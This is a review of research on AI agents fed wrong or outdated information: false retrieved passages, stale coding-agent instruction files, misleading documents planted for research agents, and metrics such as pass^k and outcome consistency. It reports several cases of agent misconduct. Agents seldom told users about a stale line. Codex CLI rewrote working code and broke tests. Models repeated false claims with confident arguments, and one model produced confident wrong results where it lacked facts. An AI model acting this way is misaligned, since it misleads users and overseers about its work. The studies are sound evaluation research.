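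The checks in the instruction explain part of this. A fluent false passage is relevant, contains an answer and doesn't contradict itself, so it passes all of Verify's checks. The model is then told to treat the passage as primary, which leads it to favor the passage. To separate the two effects, Lai and Huang used 902 of the newer questions to test an instruction that gave the passage priority without asking for any checks. It raised the adoption rate above the baseline in all five models tested, from 82% to 97% in o4-mini. The rate was lower with Verify than with that instruction in all five, so the checks helped, but in o4-mini they reversed only about 2 points of the 15-point increase. The instructions also differed in wording, so the split between the two effects is approximate.

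Verify also did harm when passages were true, lowering GPT-5.1's accuracy on older events from 92% to 63%, mostly because the model declined to answer. Wang and colleagues found a similar drop in accuracy when they told models to use only applicable passages and otherwise abstain. The share misled by inapplicable passages fell from 29% to 15%, but accuracy when models saw only a correct passage fell from 99% to 91%. The share misled by false passages fell only from 75% to 69%, since a false passage can still be applicable.

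A different instruction worked better on older events. It told the model that the passage might be deliberately misleading and that it should prioritize its own knowledge. This restored 82–99% of the correct answers that Verify had displaced, and accuracy with true passages changed by less than a point from the baseline. But the instruction can only help when the model already knows the answer. On questions about older events that the models couldn't answer without a passage, they still adopted 44–85% of the false answers.

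The newer events are the better comparison for the shop, because the models could seldom answer those questions from their training. Their closed-book accuracy on them was at most 10%, and under the baseline instruction they adopted 72–94% of the false answers. Where Verify reduced this share, it did so almost entirely by making models decline to answer. Of 247 false answers that Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped giving, 243 became refusals and 4 became correct answers. The shop's agent likewise can't correct the page through more careful reasoning if it doesn't know the refund limit.

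Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the passages and judged the answers in this study, and no human checked its judgments. A second model agreed with it on 92% of a sample, so gross errors are unlikely.

### Why a model repeats what it could have corrected

In many of these experiments, the model repeated the source's error even though it knew the right answer or could recognise the wrong one. Wang and colleagues asked their models in a separate conversation whether the inapplicable passages applied to the question. The models correctly ruled out 62% of them. On questions they had answered correctly without a passage, they still followed 20% of the passages they had ruled out.

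Kawada and Kellis found a much wider gap with logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists conditions on a set of true-or-false variables, and the task is to find values that satisfy all of them. Checking a solution is much easier than finding one, since it only requires going through the conditions one at a time. When a tool or a user proposed values that broke at least one condition, all twelve models adopted them 93–100% of the time. When asked whether the same values were valid and given room to work through the question, eleven of the twelve models rejected at least 90% of them. Qwen3-32B adopted every invalid proposal when solving the puzzles, even though it rejected all of them when checking.

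The models could do the check but mostly didn't unless asked. In later experiments on science problems, where they were free to reason before answering, ten of the twelve typically used no more than 33 of the 4,096 tokens available. Gemma-4-31B was an exception. It adopted 93% of the wrong proposals when it had to answer immediately, 45% when it reasoned briefly and 21% when it reasoned at length. Agents that reason at length by default may therefore do better than these results suggest, but only on mistakes that reasoning can expose, unlike the one on the refund page.

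The wording of a task can also discourage correction. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 requests that each contained a false claim. One was for a summary of the speech in which Einstein accepted a Nobel Prize for his theory of relativity, though his prize was for other work. They presented each request alone, and then as part of a routine task with a background story, a required format and an instruction that discouraged extra comments. They use the term "suppressed correction" for cases where a model corrects the claim when the request is presented alone but goes along with it in the routine task.

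| Model | Corrected alone | Corrected within a task | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 15.0% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 17.3% | 81.2% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 96.3% | 50.7% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 52.3% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% | 19.3% |

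The last column covers only claims that the model corrected when they were presented alone, and shows the share it let pass within a task. These rates may overstate how often a single request would fail, because Chen and colleagues prepared up to ten task versions of each claim, and the typical model needed between one and four tries before it complied. An instruction to avoid extra comments is also a fairly direct request not to correct anything, but businesses often give such instructions. A customer-service agent told to answer briefly, in a set format and without commentary is in much the same position. The false claims here came from users, so the rates for claims in a knowledge base could be higher or lower.

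Chen and colleagues argue that the models register the error internally even when they don't mention it. In Qwen3.5-9B, the model's uncertainty about the words of the false claim was almost the same with and without the task (a correlation of 0.96). This is weak evidence, since the same words should produce similar readings whether or not the model recognises them as false. A second experiment, which compared the model's internal activity when it corrected claims with its activity when it complied, is more convincing. When the researchers added that difference to the model's activity as it answered, it corrected 58% of claims it had previously let pass, which it could hardly have done unless it already had the facts. The change also cut its score on a general reasoning test from 78% to 61%, so it isn't yet a practical fix. Just telling the model to check facts raised corrections from zero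 to 21%.

The answer may reach the customer with little sign of any conflict. Lai and Huang retested o4-mini on 31 questions it had answered correctly until the Verify instruction led it to a false passage's answer. This time they told it to state what it knew, compare that with the passage and then answer. It gave the false answer on 27, without mentioning its earlier answer or pointing out a conflict, and some of its longer replies supported the false claim with arguments. Kawada and Kellis found that a model's stated reasons can follow its answer instead of leading to it. When they altered the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B so that it stopped adopting a number it had been shown, its later verdict on that number changed to match. A customer who asks the shop's agent whether it's sure about the 30 days may therefore get the same wrong number with a confident explanation.

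## What happens when a wrong entry guides actions?

Suppose the shop now lets its agent issue refunds as well as answer questions about them. The agent reads "30 days" on the policy page and refunds a customer who bought a lamp 25 days ago. The mistake costs the shop money, and the customer has no reason to complain. But an agent that acts can also encounter evidence that an entry is wrong. If the payment software rejected refunds after 14 days, the agent would get an error message that an agent that only answers questions would never see.

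Most of the evidence on this comes from coding agents, which edit a program's files, run commands and test the result.

### Why one outdated line reaches every session

Many software projects include a file of instructions for coding agents. One common format is AGENTS.md, "a README for agents" that more than 60,000 open-source projects use. Another is CLAUDE.md, the format for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. These files typically list the commands that build and test the program, the location of important code, and style rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, and teams share the file through version control, the system that distributes a project's code to everyone working on it.

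The shop's agent sees the refund page only if a search returns it, but a coding agent's software loads the instruction file for every task. If a developer moves a folder and forgets to update the file, every later session starts with the old location for everyone on the team. Switching to another company's agent may not help, since several read AGENTS.md.

Outdated lines seem to be fairly common. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, checked the instruction files of 356 public projects for names of functions, files and other code that had existed when the instruction file was added but had since disappeared. They flagged at least one such name in 23% of projects, and the typical affected project had just one. The 23% figure is rough, since only 32 of the 50 flagged names that one researcher checked by hand were definitely outdated, but the method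 also missed any name that developers added to the instruction file later.

### Following a path that no longer exists

In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) tested how outdated lines in instruction files affect agents, using three lines from real projects. The first was a command for running tests in a folder that the developers had since moved. The second was a step in a procedure for adding a component, which also referred to an old folder. The third gave the former location of a piece of code. Each line had once been correct and had remained through at least two later edits of its file.

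They planted 22 small bugs in these projects, one per task, and asked Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both running in Claude Code, to fix them. Each task came in three versions, with the line left stale, corrected or removed. The code and the bug stayed the same, so differences in results between the versions come from the line. They repeated each task five to seven times, for a total of 732 runs.

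| Outdated line | Used old path: stale | Used old path: corrected | Used old path: removed | Fixed bug: stale | Fixed bug: corrected | Fixed bug: removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 77 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| Code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 84 of 84 | 84 of 84 | 84 of 84 |

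The agents fixed nearly every bug regardless of the line's content, so the harm was wasted work rather than failure. They followed a line when the task led them to it. Every fix ends with running the tests, so almost every run used the outdated test command. None of the tasks needed the code location, and no run used it.

The clearest difference was for Sonnet with the test command, where it typically made 7.8 tool calls with the stale line and 5.8 with the corrected one. Mehtiyev and colleagues couldn't detect a difference in the other cases, partly because Haiku's runs varied so much, and they treat even the Sonnet result as exploratory. Two extra calls add little work, but they may recur in every session that reaches the line, while correcting the line takes one edit.

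The test command failed without Claude Code flagging an error, which is more worrying than the extra calls. The testing program couldn't find the folder, ran no tests and stopped with an error. But the agents had shortened its output by passing it through a second program that keeps only the first or last few lines. That program worked, and the computer reported its success instead of the testing program's error. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale line, the first check of the fix tested nothing. The agents usually recovered and ran the right tests a couple of calls later, but an agent that stopped after the empty test could have reported a bug as fixed when it wasn't.

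For the two outdated lines that agents followed, they recovered in 130 of 133 runs but told the user about the line in only 21. No agent suggested correcting the line or edited an instruction file. The task was only to fix a bug, so the agents weren't disobeying, but the same line remains for the next session. The final code doesn't reveal the problem either. On four of the eight test-command tasks, Sonnet produced exactly the same fix in all 15 runs, five with each version of the line.

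These bugs were easy and both models came from one company, so with harder tasks or other agents, some of the wasted work might become failures.

### When the file contradicts the code

An agent that looks in a missing folder usually finds out quickly, but an outdated style rule is harder to notice because code that follows it can still work. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file required one convention and all the existing code used another. In one project, the file told agents to report messages with Python's print function, while every module used the project's logging system. The projects covered 16 kinds of convention. For each kind, the option required by the file in some projects was the one used by the code in others, so a model's own preferences couldn't explain the result.

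Two agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol, then added a feature to each project. Each feature required four or five choices between the conventions. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of these choices and the code in 4.2%, and the rest matched neither.

Claude Code mentioned the conflict between the file and the existing code in 79 of 80 final replies, but still mostly followed the file. In one reply it described the existing modules as going against CLAUDE.md. Codex CLI mentioned a conflict in only 2 of 80 replies. It also rewrote existing code in 20 runs to bring it into line with the file, and after 17 of those runs the code no longer passed the tests that came with the project. An outdated instruction can therefore break working code when an agent applies it.

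Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, which applies to every project. It told the agent to follow the existing code when code and documentation disagree, and to report each inconsistency. The results changed dramatically:

| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 4.2% | 91.4% |
| Runs in which Codex CLI rewrote existing code | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
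| Runs that passed all tests | 89.4% | 100% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 81 of 160 | 160 of 160 |

Xu and Wu attribute the original behaviour to how the agent receives the two sources. The software presents the instruction file as an instruction, while the code arrives as the output of a file-reading tool. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output, since otherwise anyone could redirect an agent by hiding commands in a web page. This explanation is plausible, but the success of the sentence telling agents to prefer the code is weak evidence for it, because a direct order would probably work whatever the reason agents had for preferring the file. A better test would be to supply the same outdated rule as tool output and see whether agents still followed it.

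The sentence also tells an agent which source to trust without helping it work out which one is outdated. In these projects, the file was always the one at fault. But suppose a team decides to switch from print to logging and writes down the new rule before updating its old code. The sentence would then make agents keep using print. Asking agents to report each conflict is safer, because a report is useful whichever source is wrong.

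### Is it better to delete an outdated line or correct it?

Deleting a wrong line is easier than correcting it, and sometimes nobody knows the right replacement. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) also tested agents on a written standard that conflicted with existing code, and the agents followed the standard in all 39 trials. In a further comparison, agents wrote the better form of code in 100% of choices when the standard called for it, 33% when they had no standard and only the existing code as an example, and 0% when the standard called for the worse form. For conventions like these, an outdated standard is worse than none, so deleting it is an improvement even without a replacement.

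Deleting the line helped less with the test command in Mehtiyev and colleagues' study. It stopped almost all use of the old folder, but Sonnet needed as many calls as with the stale line because it had to work out how to run the tests. With the procedure, some agents guessed the old folder from the layout of the code even though no instruction mentioned it. Correcting the line was the best option in both studies.

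Deletion also assumes that an agent without the information will look for it or ask. Mohammadi and colleagues withheld every fact that a task required and recorded how often agents said they couldn't proceed. Claude Opus said so in all eight trials, while GPT-5 in Codex CLI never did and produced a confident wrong result every time.

### Cases from working projects

*Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes building a 108,000-line multiplayer simulation with Claude Code, which consulted 34 documents about how the simulation's parts worked. At least twice, outdated documents led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes. In the one case described in detail, a document about combat still referred to statistics that the program had since started calculating differently. The agent therefore ran the damage calculations through the old system.

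The code looked correct, and both problems appeared only in testing, later in the same session. Vasilopoulos still had to trace the cause by hand. The count of two is a minimum, because it includes only the mistakes that somebody noticed. Keeping all the project's instructions and documents current took one to two hours a week, even with a script that warned when code had changed and its document hadn't.

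An agent's wrong answer can do the same damage as a wrong action if a person acts on it. Amazon has acknowledged an incident on its shopping site in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The wider role of AI in Amazon's outages is disputed. Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that an internal document had initially linked a pattern of incidents to AI-assisted changes, but Amazon maintains that only one incident involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code.

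### Does the agent notice?

In question answering, models often adopted false passages because nothing else available to them showed the mistake. A coding agent has the advantage of being able to run the program, and it seems to rely on this heavily. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026), a study of 3,033 interactions between coding agents and documentation, didn't observe agents checking their results against the documents they had read, possibly because running the tests takes less effort. Tests can expose a missing folder or a broken calculation, but they rarely fail because new code uses print instead of logging.

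Agents that do research have less to test a claim against, because most of what they encounter is more documents. A deep-research agent plans an investigation, runs many searches and writes a long report. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) added misleading documents to the material available to such agents. No report adopted the false conclusion without these documents, but an average of 55% did after one was added, across six combinations of agent and model. Adding up to four more raised this only to about 58–61%. For Google's Gemini Deep Research, however, the rate doubled from 27% with one document to 54% with three.

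These documents were more persuasive than most ordinary mistakes because, by default, they imitated research papers from prestigious institutions. Still, further research after exposure seems to help. Agents adopted the false conclusion in about 41% of reports when they saw it before starting their research, and in 86% when they saw it just before writing. Earlier exposure left them more time to find contradicting evidence. Telling agents to verify claims, or having another agent check the finished report, reduced adoption but didn't eliminate it.

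An agent may not look for a correction even when one is available. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six short memories about a business and let them check the sources of two before making a decision. One memory contained a rule against a certain discount because it had previously driven customers away. A newer record had withdrawn the rule, and any agent that checked the memory would see that record. In the main experiment, agents left the memory unchecked in 118 of 150 cases and followed the outdated rule in 116. When Nakayashiki used one of each agent's two checks on that memory, agents made the decision that fitted the newer record in 145 of 150 cases.

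The agents evidently accepted the correction once they saw it, but had used their checks elsewhere. In a later experiment, they checked the outdated memory 17% of the time when they had two checks and 89% when they had four. With only two checks, telling them to prioritize memories that limit an option they were considering also solved most of the problem. Checking worked because every check led straight to the newer record. The shop's policy page has no newer record attached, and if the payment software also accepts refunds up to 30 days, the agent can issue them all year without seeing an error.

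## How can answers become more uniform without becoming more accurate?

An agent that gets 40% of its answers wrong could be wrong 40% of the time on every question, or every time on 40% of the questions. Its accuracy is 60% in both cases, because accuracy depends only on the share of answers that are wrong. A faulty knowledge base tends to concentrate errors on the questions whose entries are wrong. Repeated answers to the same question then become more uniform, while the total number of mistakes can stay the same or rise.

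### Measures for repeated runs

Suppose an agent attempts each task several times, and let *p* be its chance of success on one run of a given task. If the runs are independent, three common measures are:

*pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

*pass^k = average over tasks of pᵏ*

*outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²*

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. It suits work such as coding, where someone can test several attempts and keep one that works. Pass^k is the chance that all *k* runs succeed, which matters more in customer service, where each customer gets one attempt. Rabanser and colleagues measured outcome consistency for the airline agent. If an agent always fails a task, both pass measures are 0 but outcome consistency is 1.

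Nobody knows *p* exactly, so evaluators estimate these measures from a limited number of runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) does this by counting sets of runs. If an agent succeeds on 6 of 10 runs, 6 of the 252 possible sets of five runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 6/252, or about 0.02. Raising 6/10 to the fifth power gives about 0.08, and that shortcut overstates pass^k on average.

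Bjarnason and colleagues ran one coding agent ten times on each of 500 software tasks. Its success rate on a single run was 34.4%. Its pass@5, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds, was 52.9%, and its pass^5, the chance that all five succeed, was 15.5%. If every task had been equally hard for the agent, pass@5 would have been about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. If the agent had always succeeded or always failed at each task, both would have been 34.4%. Real agents fall between these extremes, and a knowledge base can move them towards always succeeding or always failing at each task without changing their average success rate.

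### The same accuracy with different errors

Suppose an agent working closed-book answers each question correctly with probability 0.6 on every independent run. It is then given a knowledge base with one entry per question, 40% of them wrong, and it always copies the entry.

| | Closed-book | With the knowledge base |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.04 | 1 |
| Questions right on all five runs (pass^5) | 7.8% | 60% |
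| Questions right on at least one of five runs (pass@5) | 99.0% | 60% |
| Questions with both right and wrong answers | 91.2% | 0% |
| Questions wrong on all five runs | 1.0% | 40% |

If people ask 1,000 questions five times each, about 2,000 of the 5,000 answers are wrong in both columns. Closed-book, about 912 of the questions get a mixture of right and wrong answers, so someone who asks again has a good chance of noticing a problem. With the knowledge base, no question gets a mixture. The rise in pass^5 helps people whose questions have correct entries, since they can now depend on the answer, but people who ask one of the other 400 questions will never get the right answer.

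A little algebra shows how much room there is for this. Let *a* be the agent's accuracy, which is the average of *p* over all the questions. Then 2*p* − 1 equals (2*a* − 1) + 2(*p* − *a*). Squaring this and averaging over the questions gives

*outcome consistency = (2a − 1)² + 4 × variance of p across questions*

because *p* − *a* averages to zero and the middle term of the square disappears. At 60% accuracy the first part is always 0.04. The second part can be anything from 0, when every question has the same success rate, to 0.96, when every question is either always right or always wrong. High accuracy therefore forces an agent to be fairly consistent (at 90%, the minimum is 0.64), but perfect consistency is possible at any accuracy.

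Accuracy can also fall while pass^k rises. If 90% of the entries in the example were wrong, accuracy would drop from 60% to 10%, but pass^5 would rise from 7.8% to 10%. If an evaluation reported only pass^5, the less accurate agent would look like an improvement.

The example exaggerates the change because real agents know some things well and others badly, which makes their closed-book answers more consistent than the example assumes. If the agent had a 90% chance of answering correctly on each of half the questions and a 30% chance on each of the rest, its accuracy would still be 60%, but outcome consistency would start at 0.40 and pass^5 at about 30%.

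### Why a few runs overstate consistency

An agent that has run only once on each task has either succeeded or failed every time, so its measured outcome consistency is always 1. More runs reduce this error but don't remove it. The measured success rate scatters around the true one, and squaring turns scatter in either direction into a higher score. With *K* runs per task, the average result is

*measured consistency = true consistency + (1 − true consistency) / K*

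The closed-book agent above has a true value of 0.04, but it would score about 0.23 with five runs and about 0.07 with thirty. The agent with the knowledge base scores 1 with any number of runs. Testing with few runs therefore makes the knowledge base's effect on consistency look smaller than it is.

Rabanser and colleagues used five runs without correcting for this, so their scores are probably somewhat high. The corrected score is (*K* × measured − 1) / (*K* − 1), which turns a measured 0.6 into 0.5. The correction wouldn't change the order of the models, which all had the same number of runs, and it strengthens the finding that their consistency was low. Anyone comparing scores between studies should also check the formula, because Rabanser and colleagues stated theirs incorrectly in an earlier preprint.

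Counts of questions that an agent always gets wrong have the same problem. The closed-book agent has no such questions, but it would get 16% of all questions wrong both times in two runs and 6.4% wrong every time in three runs. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied whether models' errors are systematic or random. They took at least 30 samples per question and found this was enough for stable estimates.

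### Agreement on right answers and on wrong ones

Comparing the answers themselves, instead of only counting successes, lets evaluators split agreement into two parts.

In the earlier refund example, the closed-book agent gave two customers the same answer with probability 0.28. This is the sum of 0.16 for both getting the correct answer, 14 days, and 0.12 for both getting the same wrong answer. With the faulty policy page, the agent always gives both customers the same wrong answer, so the probability of agreement rises to 1 while the probability of agreement on the correct answer falls to 0.

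*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that audit hospital records. The agents answer questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan, and choose between yes, no and two kinds of "can't tell". They attempt each case three times. The paper reports the share of cases they get right every time (pass^3) and the share where they give the same wrong answer every time. These add up to the share of cases with the same verdict on all three attempts.

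Their results show that an agent can agree with itself on more cases and still be consistently right on fewer. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same verdict every time on 78.4% of cases, against 77.0% for GPT-5.5, but it was right every time on only 59.5%, against 63.5%. Sol's stable wrong answers made up 18.9% of cases, against 13.5% for GPT-5.5. The test had just 148 cases, so these gaps amount to between two and eight cases each and can't establish which agent is better.

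Some answers that seem consistently wrong are correct answers that the marking scheme doesn't allow for, so they are marked wrong on every run. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), 52 of 61 consistent results on hard tasks were marked wrong, but about 30% of those 52 were correct answers in different words.

### When variation helps

Less variation usually improves numerical estimates. The standard way to score them is squared error, whose average is the square of the bias plus the variance, so reducing the variance always helps if the bias stays the same. Reducing variation doesn't always help when each answer is simply right or wrong.

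Domingos, in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition and its Applications*, worked out what happens in that case. The "main prediction" for a question is the most frequent answer. Bias, *B*, is 0 if the main prediction is right and 1 if it is wrong. Variance, *V*, is the chance that an answer differs from the main prediction. If each question has one fixed right answer, the error rate is

*V, when the main prediction is right*

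*1 − rV, when the main prediction is wrong*

where *r* is the share of the differing answers that are right. Variation adds errors to a question the agent usually gets right and removes them from a question it usually gets wrong. With only two possible answers, *r* is 1, because anything other than the wrong answer must be the right one. With more, only the deviations that land on the right answer help.

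Suppose the refund limit is 14 days, but an agent asked about it says 30 days 50% of the time, 14 days 30% of the time and 7 days 20% of the time. Its main prediction, 30, is wrong, and *V*, the share of answers that differ from it, is 0.5. Of those answers, 60% are right, so *r* is 0.6 and the error rate is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. If the agent always gave its most common answer, the error rate would rise to 1. If the true limit were 30 days, the same change would reduce the error rate from 0.5 to 0.

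Domingos described how a model's answer changes when developers retrain it on different data. Hägele and colleagues apply the same kind of analysis to repeated runs of one fixed model, which is the relevant case here. They use several versions of the decomposition to calculate the share of a model's error that comes from variance. A share of zero means that every error is consistent.

In the earlier example with 60% accuracy, the closed-book agent's main prediction is right on every question, so *B* is 0 and the whole 40% error rate is variance. The knowledge base reduces the variance to zero but makes the main prediction wrong on 40% of the questions. The error rate is still 40%, but all of it is now bias.

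Taking the most common of several answers also reduces variance. With two possible answers per question, voting over five attempts would raise the closed-book agent's accuracy from 60% to 68%, and voting over 25 would raise it to 85%. With the knowledge base, accuracy would stay at 60% with any number of attempts, because the agent would give the same answer each time. Two agents with the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how much they gain from voting.

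Voting can also lower accuracy when there is no knowledge base. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, cite earlier evidence that this can happen on hard questions, as one would expect if the most common answer to many of them is wrong. They studied why the votes agree when the majority is wrong. They estimated how often a model gives each wrong answer to a question, simulated independent votes with those frequencies, and compared the result with the real votes.

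For five open models, the simulated votes agreed about as strongly as the real ones on both graduate science questions and competition mathematics, so a stable preference for one wrong answer was enough to explain the agreement. For GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement on the science questions but only 59–78% on the mathematics, so its votes weren't fully independent. Formulas such as *pᵏ* would then understate how often an agent gives the same answer every time. However, GPT-4.1 went through a different sampling procedure from the open models, so Zhang and colleagues can't tell whether the models or the procedures caused the difference.

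### How many wrong entries cancel out the right ones?

A knowledge base can make answers more uniform whether it raises accuracy or lowers it. Which of these happens depends on how many entries are wrong and how the model handles them. Let *g* be the agent's accuracy when the entry is right, *s* its accuracy when the entry is wrong, and *b* its closed-book accuracy. If a fraction *e* of questions have wrong entries, accuracy with the knowledge base is

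*(1 − e)g + es = g − e(g − s)*

The knowledge base helps only if this is greater than *b*, which means

*e < (g − b) / (g − s)*

The right-hand side is the break-even error rate. For an agent that copies everything, *g* is 1 and *s* is 0, so the break-even rate is 1 − *b*, which is the agent's own closed-book error rate. Accuracy didn't change in the example because the agent and the entries were both wrong 40% of the time.

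Yang and colleagues report the three numbers needed to calculate break-even rates, from tests with clean and damaged reference articles, but don't calculate the rates themselves. In the table, *s* comes from the tests with articles in which a wrong answer replaced the right one. The gain is *g* − *b*, the loss is *b* − *s*, and the break-even rate is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

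| Model | Gain from a right entry (points) | Loss from a wrong entry (points) | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16.9 | 53.2 | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7 | 34.5 | 27% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.8 | 26.7 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3 | 15.1 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.1 | 3.9 | 84% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Opus 4.6 can both tolerate a very bad knowledge base, but for opposite reasons. Llama answers few of the questions correctly alone, so wrong articles can displace few correct answers. Opus answers most of them correctly alone and mostly keeps its answer when an article is wrong. Qwen3-32B is the most vulnerable because it also answers most of them correctly alone but readily abandons those answers when an article is wrong. With 30% of entries wrong, its accuracy would fall from 83% closed-book to 79%, while Llama's would rise from 42% to 77%. At a 10% error rate, which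 would be poor for a well-kept knowledge base, all five models would still gain accuracy.

These rates are rough. The statistical margin on Qwen3-32B's closed-book score alone means its break-even rate could be anywhere from 20% to 28%. Prior exposure to the exam questions probably inflated *b*, so the rates would tend to be higher for unfamiliar material.

The calculation also assumes that each question has either right entries or wrong ones. When a search returns both, models often still answer correctly, so a knowledge base could contain more errors before it did harm. The calculation further assumes that mistakes fall on questions at random. If they are concentrated on subjects the model knows little about, the model will resist them less, which lowers both *s* and the break-even rate. The rate *e* is a share of the questions people ask, not of the documents. If half of the questions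 a shop receives are about refunds, one wrong refund page makes *e* at least 50%, even if the other 99 pages are perfect.

Finally, the formula treats every answer that isn't correct as equally harmful. For private facts such as the shop's policies, closed-book accuracy is close to zero, so the break-even rate is close to 100% and almost any knowledge base appears worthwhile. But an agent without the policy page could say that it doesn't know the refund limit, and the customer would ask someone else. If a confident but wrong "30 days" does more harm than that, the shop should tolerate far fewer wrong entries than the formula allows.

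## Is an agent that agrees with itself more likely to be right?

Someone who doesn't know the shop's refund limit can't compare the agent's answer with the truth, but they can easily ask again and see whether the answer changes. Agents tend to be right more often when they agree with themselves. But agreement is evidence of a right answer only if wrong answers would have varied, and an agent that copies a wrong entry gives the same wrong answer each time.

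### Agents that repeat themselves are right more often

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* tested this with 8,000 runs. Agents built on four models answered 200 HotpotQA questions ten times each. Each question requires facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs, which the agents had to find among eight irrelevant ones. They could search the titles, open a paragraph or give an answer. The study counted the different routes, or sequences of these actions, that an agent took in its ten runs on each question. The last column of the table instead measures agreement by whether three runs give the same final answer.

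| Model | Accuracy, at most 2 routes | Accuracy, 4 or more routes | AUROC | Accuracy, single run | Accuracy when 3 runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 0.78 | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 0.71 | 73.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 0.69 | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.62 | 81.5% | 87.8% |

AUROC measures how well a warning signal, in this case disagreement between runs, separates failures from successes. It is the chance that a randomly chosen question the agent got wrong has a stronger signal than a randomly chosen question it got right. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Suppose an agent gave five different answers to one question it got wrong and two to the other, and gave one and three to the two questions it got right. The failure has more answers in three of the four possible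 pairs of a failure and a success, so AUROC is 0.75.

The scores in the table are probably a little high, because the study reports whichever measure of disagreement worked best for each model. Even so, disagreement was a weak sign of failure for Claude, the most accurate and most consistent of the four. Claude failed on 24% of the questions that the best rule flagged, compared with about 18% of all its questions. For Gemini, the figures were 72% and about 28%. Disagreement was still more informative than the agents' stated confidence. On a smaller set of questions, stated confidence scored between 0.48 and 0.55 for three of the models, and disagreement scored between 0.65 and 0.74.

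An agent can use this signal by answering only when three runs agree. That raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the models, although they declined 38–46% of the questions. It hardly helped Gemini, whose unanimous answers were still wrong 27% of the time. Taking the most common of three answers raised accuracy by at most 2 points for any model. According to the study, an early wrong action commits an agent to a wrong path, so its errors tend to recur and voting can't remove them.

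Easy questions probably account for much of the relationship, since agents tend to answer them both correctly and consistently. The study sorted the questions by how often the four models got them right. Among the easy ones, three models were 7 to 17 points more accurate when they took few routes, while Claude's accuracy did not differ. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer can still treat agreement as a good sign, even if it only shows that the question is easy. The explanation matters much more to a developer who hopes to make an agent more accurate by making it more consistent, because if easy questions cause both, forcing the agent to agree with itself won't help it answer the hard ones.

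Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, found a similar relationship for office tasks such as looking up a contact and sending an email. Six models attempted 19 tasks ten times each, using simulated tools. To score the similarity of two runs, Yagubyan counted the changes needed to turn one run's list of tools into the other's, divided that count by the length of the longer list, and subtracted the result from 1. If one run looks up Alice and emails her, and another only sends the email, their similarity is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. Agents completed 90.2% of runs correctly where the average similarity was at least 0.90, and 61.2% where it was lower. Whether they gave the tools the same details in each run, such as search terms, didn't predict success.

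Yagubyan concludes that stable agents aren't merely "consistently wrong". That is true on average, but about a tenth of the runs in the stable group still failed, and a correlation of 0.32 means that tool order accounted for only about 10% of the variation in success. Some of that correlation also comes from how the runs were marked. A run counted as correct only if it used every required tool, so an agent that sometimes skipped one scored lower on both stability and correctness.

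The larger problem is that the marking assumed the simulated tools always returned true data, which a faulty knowledge base does not. If the contact list had Alice's old address, the agent would look her up and send the email in the same order every time, and its tool similarity would be a perfect 1 even though none of the emails would reach her.

### Agents that repeat their failures

The relationship seems to reverse on the 36 hardest HotpotQA questions, those on which the four models averaged less than 40% success. In 61 cases, a model took at most two routes to one of these questions, and 52 of those cases were marked wrong. Three of the four models were slightly less accurate when they took few routes than when they took many.

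The reversal is mostly an artefact of the scoring, which rejected some right answers over small differences in wording, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". With more lenient scoring, accuracy was again higher when agents took few routes, by 9 to 16 points for all four models. The proportion of wrong answers is also high partly because the study defined hard questions as those the models usually got wrong. Even so, in about 36 of the 61 cases, an agent followed much the same route each time to an answer that really was wrong.

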